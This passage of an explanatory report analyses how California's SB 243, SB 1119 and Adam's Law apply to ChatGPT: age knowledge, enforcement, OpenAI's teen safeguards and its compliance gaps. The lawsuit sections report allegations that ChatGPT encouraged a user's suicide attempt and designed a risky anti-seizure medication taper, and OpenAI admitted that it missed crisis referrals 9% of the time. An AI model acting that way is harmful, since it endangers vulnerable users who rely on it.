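If SB 243 covers ChatGPT, its crisis protocol and general disclosures apply to users of any age. The break reminders and other duties toward minors apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is under 18. The statute does not define "knows" or require operators to find out users' ages, so a company that never asked might owe these duties to very few people. Tech Oversight withdrew its support partly for this reason, arguing that operators can easily ignore such a standard.

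OpenAI most clearly knows that a user is a minor if the user gives an age under 18 when opening an account. A remark in a conversation, such as a mention of ninth-grade homework, is a harder case, because OpenAI's computers receive the information but perhaps no employee sees it. ZwillGen considers it unclear when regulators would treat an operator as knowing a user's age, and advises companies to plan for chat histories that clearly indicate it.

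An age-prediction estimate is even weaker evidence that OpenAI knows a user is a minor. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and a system flags 90 of them but also flags 45 of the 900 adults. Two-thirds of the flagged users (90 of 135) are minors, which is good reason for caution but hardly knowledge about any one of them. But OpenAI automatically places users in ChatGPT for Teens if its system estimates that they are under 18, and a plaintiff could argue that a company that treats someone as a minor knows that the person is one. OpenAI could answer that it is only being careful, and that a court should not penalize it for protecting more people than the law requires. OpenAI's answer seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "knows," at least where the estimate is the only evidence.

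A signal from the user's device would more clearly establish what OpenAI knows about the user's age. Under AB 1043, another 2025 California law, parents will be able to set up a child's device from 2027 so that it sends apps an age range: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats a developer that receives the signal as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores it. This also applies when the same user visits the developer's website instead of the app. But ZwillGen notes that AB 1043 appears to require only downloaded apps to request the signal, so OpenAI might never receive one for someone who uses ChatGPT only in a browser.

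In January 2026, Padilla's SB 300 proposed changing "knows" to "actual knowledge." The Senate Judiciary Committee presented the bill as strengthening SB 243, which seems odd because lawyers often consider actual knowledge a demanding standard. The change would probably have helped by matching AB 1043's wording, so that a device signal would clearly trigger the duties toward minors. The bill would also have required operators to prevent sexually explicit material for minors, whereas SB 243 requires only reasonable measures to do so.

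SB 1119 then deleted the duties that SB 300 would have amended. It set no later date for the deletion, so SB 243's special duties toward known minors should end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements apply. Device signals begin in 2027, too late to help prove what an operator knew in 2026. SB 1119 kept SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, although a cable industry group had asked for New York's narrower wording to be used in AB 1988, a bill on pausing chatbots during a crisis.

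### Who can sue?

SB 243 relies entirely on private lawsuits for enforcement. Daily Journal points out that the law provides no civil penalties and gives the attorney general no specific power to enforce it. The right to sue is not limited to users, so a bereaved parent may be able to bring a claim.

The attorney general may still be able to enforce SB 243 indirectly. California's Unfair Competition Law lets public prosecutors seek penalties for business practices that break other laws, and SB 243's remedies are in addition to those available under other laws. A prosecutor could therefore argue that operating ChatGPT without an adequate crisis protocol is an unlawful business practice.

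Adults will still depend on SB 243, but for children, SB 1119 lets prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over breaches of the main safety duties, but emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress" and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

### What the lawsuits have relied on so far

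Most of the known claims in the many lawsuits against OpenAI rest on laws other than SB 243. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, announced coordinated suits against the company on 14 October 2026. Many of their allegations resemble earlier state claims against Meta, and a California statute would be of little use to these states. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (KSBY, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. It is unclear whether that complaint also cites SB 243.

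Lines v. OpenAI, filed in July 2026, illustrates why SB 243 has been slow to reach the courts. It appears to be the San Francisco case described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The alleged harm occurred in 2025, before SB 243 took effect. The plaintiff argues that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a statute, but he relies on medical-licensing laws rather than SB 243.

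SB 243 could make that kind of argument easier for people harmed since January 2026. California courts presume negligence if a defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belongs to the group it protects. A plaintiff who relies on medical-licensing laws has to persuade the court that a chatbot was practicing medicine. SB 243 was written to protect chatbot users from suicide and self-harm, so it fits such cases much better. A plaintiff could sue under SB 243 directly and also use it to support a negligence claim.

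The plaintiff would still have to prove a violation. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts and received no crisis referral, the family could argue that this one failure broke the law. OpenAI could reply that SB 243 requires it to maintain a protocol, and that it can do so even if the protocol misses a case. The law's text supports both readings. The family would have a stronger case if OpenAI hadn't followed its published protocol, or if the same failure had happened many times.

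These duties don't cover some recent harms. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died in 2026 allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. SB 243 was in force, but it has no rule on medical advice.

SB 1119 could also end claims over the duties toward minors that it deletes. California courts have often held that repealing a purely statutory right ends pending lawsuits based on it, unless the legislature preserves them, and SB 1119 does not expressly preserve these claims. OpenAI could therefore argue that a teenager who did not receive break reminders in 2026 can no longer recover for that once the deletion takes effect. Claims over the crisis protocol do not face this risk, because SB 1119 keeps it in place for users of every age.

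## How do ChatGPT's teen and mental-health features compare with the legal duties?

ChatGPT has features that correspond to most of SB 243's duties, and OpenAI introduced several of them before the law took effect. It is harder to tell how well they work, because most of the published evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests. Adam's Law requires much more than SB 243. By July 2027, OpenAI will have to limit how long children can use ChatGPT by default, turn off memory for users under 16 unless a parent allows it, and perhaps change how it determines users' ages.

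### How the features developed

By early September 2025, ChatGPT was directing users who expressed suicidal intent to crisis hotlines, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks to users of all ages on 4 August, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025).

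OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued and two weeks before Newsom signed SB 243. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can manage some of the teenager's settings. The original options, listed in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), let parents set quiet hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, turn off memory, voice or image generation, and stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's conversations.

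In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The first, according to OpenAI, is to put teenagers' safety ahead of conflicting goals. The principles also include encouraging offline relationships and treating teenagers as neither small children nor adults. OpenAI has since tightened them so that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings.

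OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026, as it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the general topics of their conversations, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of their account. It can override the date of birth the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that the system makes mistakes. An adult wrongly flagged as under 18 can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID.

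On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined these features in ChatGPT for Teens. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. This version adds more frequent break reminders, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, and a study mode that guides students through a problem instead of giving them the answer.

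### What parents can see

Parents receive alerts only if they have a linked account. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three triggers: a serious concern about self-harm, signs of disordered eating that could threaten the teenager's health, and the deactivation of the teenager's account over conversations about violence. OpenAI added the violence trigger in July 2026 and announced the disordered-eating trigger in August.

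When software flags a conversation for self-harm, trained reviewers decide whether to contact the parent. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the company aims to make any such contact within an hour of the teenager's message, in remarks quoted by The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The parent gets a short description of the concern and, where available, advice on support. Parents cannot read the conversation, browse the chat history or watch what the teenager is doing.

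Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI tells the parent, but the safety alerts stop. The alerts therefore depend on the teenager's cooperation, and a teenager who wants to hide a crisis has a reason to unlink. Adults can use a separate option, Trusted Contact, to choose one person for OpenAI to notify if it identifies a serious concern about suicide.

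### How ChatGPT measures up to SB 243

| SB 243 duty | ChatGPT feature | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is AI if they could be misled | Its name and branding; extra cues for teenagers | What notice an adult who was misled would see |
| Maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm, with crisis referrals | Referrals to hotlines; models trained to respond safely | How often referrals fail in ordinary use |
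| Publish details of the protocol | Help pages and safety reports that describe parts of it | Whether OpenAI has published it as a protocol |
| Remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours | Whether it repeats in long sessions |
| Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for known minors | Limits on sexual content and role-play | How often the limits fail |
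| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Safeguards for teenagers, but not necessarily this warning | Whether and where OpenAI displays it |

The 90-minute figure comes from a CNN report carried in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections*. A teenager who chats without a pause would see the first reminder halfway through SB 243's three-hour period. The law would then require another by four and a half hours, so one reminder would not be enough for a five-hour session. The Next Web reports that the reminders also stress that ChatGPT is an AI, so they seem to cover both parts of the required message.

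OpenAI's compliance before August 2026 is more doubtful. SB 243 took effect in January 2026, but the reminders that MacRumors described in 2025 only showed users how long they had been chatting and suggested a break. If teenagers who had given their real age still received only those reminders after the law took effect, OpenAI may have omitted the required statement that the chatbot is not human.

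OpenAI does not appear to have published a document identified as its SB 243 protocol on suicide and self-harm. Its help pages explain the parental alerts, and its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models, describe how it tests replies about self-harm. The statute requires "details on the protocol" on the operator's website but prescribes no title or format, so OpenAI could argue that these documents are enough. A single page setting out the protocol would make it easier for a family or a court to check whether OpenAI had followed it.

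Many of the features go beyond SB 243, which does not require parental controls, alerts to parents, age prediction or Trusted Contact. The law does require crisis referrals, but ChatGPT was making them before the duty existed. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers within about a week of the Raines' lawsuit, so the lawsuit is a likelier motive than SB 243. But the bill was close to passing at the time and may have added to the pressure.

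### How well do the safeguards work?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was at least one user in 800. OpenAI also admitted, according to the same report, that ChatGPT failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. At that rate, 90,000 of a million users would go without a referral each week, but the real number could be much lower because the 9% probably comes from tests on deliberately difficult conversations.

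GPT-5 improved on such conversations in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions. The share of acceptable replies to users expressing an intent to harm themselves rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, and on emotional reliance it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.4% on self-harm, so about one reply in 15 to these hard prompts still broke OpenAI's rules, before any further safeguards in the product were applied. OpenAI changes its tests and warns against comparing scores from different reports, so the similar self-harm scores don't show that progress stopped for a year.

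OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes separate tests for users under 18, drawn from some of the hardest real conversations in six areas: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

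OpenAI ran those tests with the protections for minors switched on, so they measure only what happens once OpenAI has recognized a teenager. If age prediction missed 20 of every 100 teenagers who had claimed to be adults, those 20 would get the adult version. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how accurate its age prediction is. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* adds that the public does not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

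There is less evidence from outside OpenAI. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that the Family Online Safety Institute tested the parental controls with a simulated teenager's account in November 2025 and found weak age checks, exposure to risky content and delays before new settings took effect. ChatGPT for Teens came out nine months later and may have fixed some of these problems, but OpenAI still warns that some changes apply only to new conversations.

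The referral counts due under SB 243 in July 2027 will be the first figures on ChatGPT's safeguards that the law requires OpenAI to produce. They could provide a rough check on OpenAI's estimates. If a million users a week still talk to ChatGPT about suicide, and each receives one referral a week, the 2026 total should be about 52 million. A far lower number might mean that many people received no referral, or that OpenAI counted only Californians, since SB 243 is unclear about whose referrals to include.

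### What Adam's Law requires

The final text of Adam's Law, which CalMatters reproduces, lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that identifies and excludes children has few other duties under the law.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risks of physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and discrimination. They must also publish a child safety policy and take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behavior. These include encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering a child excessively.

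An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The operator sends the attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one online, but the full report stays confidential. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

Only public prosecutors can sue over the risk assessments and audits. Children and parents can sue over the crisis response, reminders, default settings and chatbot behavior, which includes showing prohibited ads during a conversation. They can seek actual damages, attorney's fees, a court order to stop the violation and any other relief the court considers proper. Adam's Law lacks SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation, so a child with a small injury may receive less money than under SB 243.

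The law does not require operators to alert parents before any harm occurs, although accounts of it differ on parental notification. If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

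Accounts also differ on which time limits remained after the negotiations, but the final text contains two. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for one hour in a single session and for two hours a day across all of the operator's chatbots. Only a linked parent can change these limits. The final text also replaces the fixed three-hour reminder with "usage reminders" and periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI, with no set interval.

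### What ChatGPT must change by July 2027

The time limits will probably be the most visible change for teenagers. ChatGPT's parental controls include quiet hours, which are off by default, but no cap on total use. Under the new defaults, a session would end after 60 minutes, before the current reminder is due. A teenager who used ChatGPT for an hour after school and returned in the evening would have one more hour. Parents must also be able to completely block access for children under 16, and push notifications must be off by default.

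The rule on chatbot memory depends on the child's age, so the two descriptions of it here are each partly right. *Adam's Law*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen (Eichen and Leong, 2026), lists disabling persistent conversational memory among the required defaults. O'Leary praised legislators for seeking to preserve "responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature."

For children under 16, memory must be off unless a linked parent turns it on. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the text allows memory by default if the operator has effective controls, for example to stop the chatbot from returning to risky topics raised in earlier conversations. A stricter reading would keep memory off for them too, but the exception would then have almost no effect. Operators may also let these teenagers reopen past conversations, as long as they do not use the conversations to build lasting profiles.

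OpenAI will have to change its current settings, which leave saved memories on by default for linked teenagers in most places. Its argument that memory helps ChatGPT notice dangerous patterns is weaker against the final text, which excludes information necessary for a child's safety from its definition of persistent conversational memory. The argument about learning is stronger, because a 14-year-old working on a long project may have to explain it again in each new conversation unless a parent turns memory on.

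**Age assurance.** OpenAI's age prediction may not be enough to comply. For apps, operators will rely mainly on the age signal from the user's device. Where that signal is not enough to determine the user's age, as often happens in a browser, they must meet the standard of California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed regulations under that law permit facial age estimation and government ID, but not a user's own statement of age. OpenAI already offers selfie and ID checks through Persona, but mostly to adults who want to leave the teen version. If the final regulations don't permit age estimates based on behavior, OpenAI may have to ask many more adults to prove their age, or give them the children's protections.

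**Crisis response.** ChatGPT's alerts to linked parents resemble one of the law's two options, but OpenAI would also have to tell the teenager that it is notifying the parent. Teenagers without a linked account would need the other option, a direct connection to a crisis line. A phone number within a reply might not count as "streamlined access."

**Personal data and health.** Two other defaults could conflict with the legal duties. OpenAI can use conversations from teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's to improve its models unless a parent objects, while Adam's Law limits the use of a child's personal information to a few necessary purposes, such as maintaining a service the child requested. OpenAI might argue that training is part of maintaining ChatGPT, but improving models for everyone sounds like a broader purpose. ChatGPT's Health feature, which can connect to a teenager's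 health data, is also on by default where available. Operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat children, unless the product is a regulated medical device. Chatbots should still be allowed to give general health information, but interpreting a particular teenager's symptoms and data might not be allowed.

OpenAI is better prepared for the rules on relationships. Its principles for teenagers already forbid romantic language, claims of consciousness and encouragement of emotional dependence. OpenAI also shows no ads to users it predicts are under 18, while the law would allow some ads that do not rely on profiling.

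### The gap in early 2027

SB 243's rules for known minors end on 1 January 2027, and the new safeguards begin on 1 July. Between those dates, neither law will require break reminders for minors, automatic notices that they are talking to AI, or specific measures against sexually explicit material.

SB 243's crisis protocol and its notice for people who could be misled will stay in force. The age assurance section of Adam's Law has no delayed date, so operators may have to start determining ages in January, half a year before most of the protections that depend on those ages take effect. ChatGPT's teenage users may notice little difference, because OpenAI has its own reasons to keep the existing features. The gap between the old duties and the new protections matters more where operators added reminders only because SB 243 required them. A teenager harmed during those months could still sue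 for negligence, but could not rely on the deleted duties for anything that happened after they ended.

### Could a court or Congress undo the laws?

It is unclear whether anyone has challenged either law in court. Adam's Law seems more vulnerable, because its age checks affect adults and its rules on what a chatbot may express invite First Amendment objections. It also depends on the 2024 social media law, so a ruling against that law's age standard could disrupt age assurance for people who use ChatGPT in a browser. Adam's Law is severable, so the rest could survive if a court struck down one part.

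Congress could override both laws by passing a statute that preempts them. At the end of August 2026, O'Leary still described California as acting "in the absence of federal action." President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The order also called for a proposal to Congress on preempting state AI laws, which should leave lawful child-safety protections alone. Adam's Law fits that exception better than SB 243's duties toward adults do. A federal statute modeled on the order could therefore keep the rules for children but remove the crisis protocol for adults.
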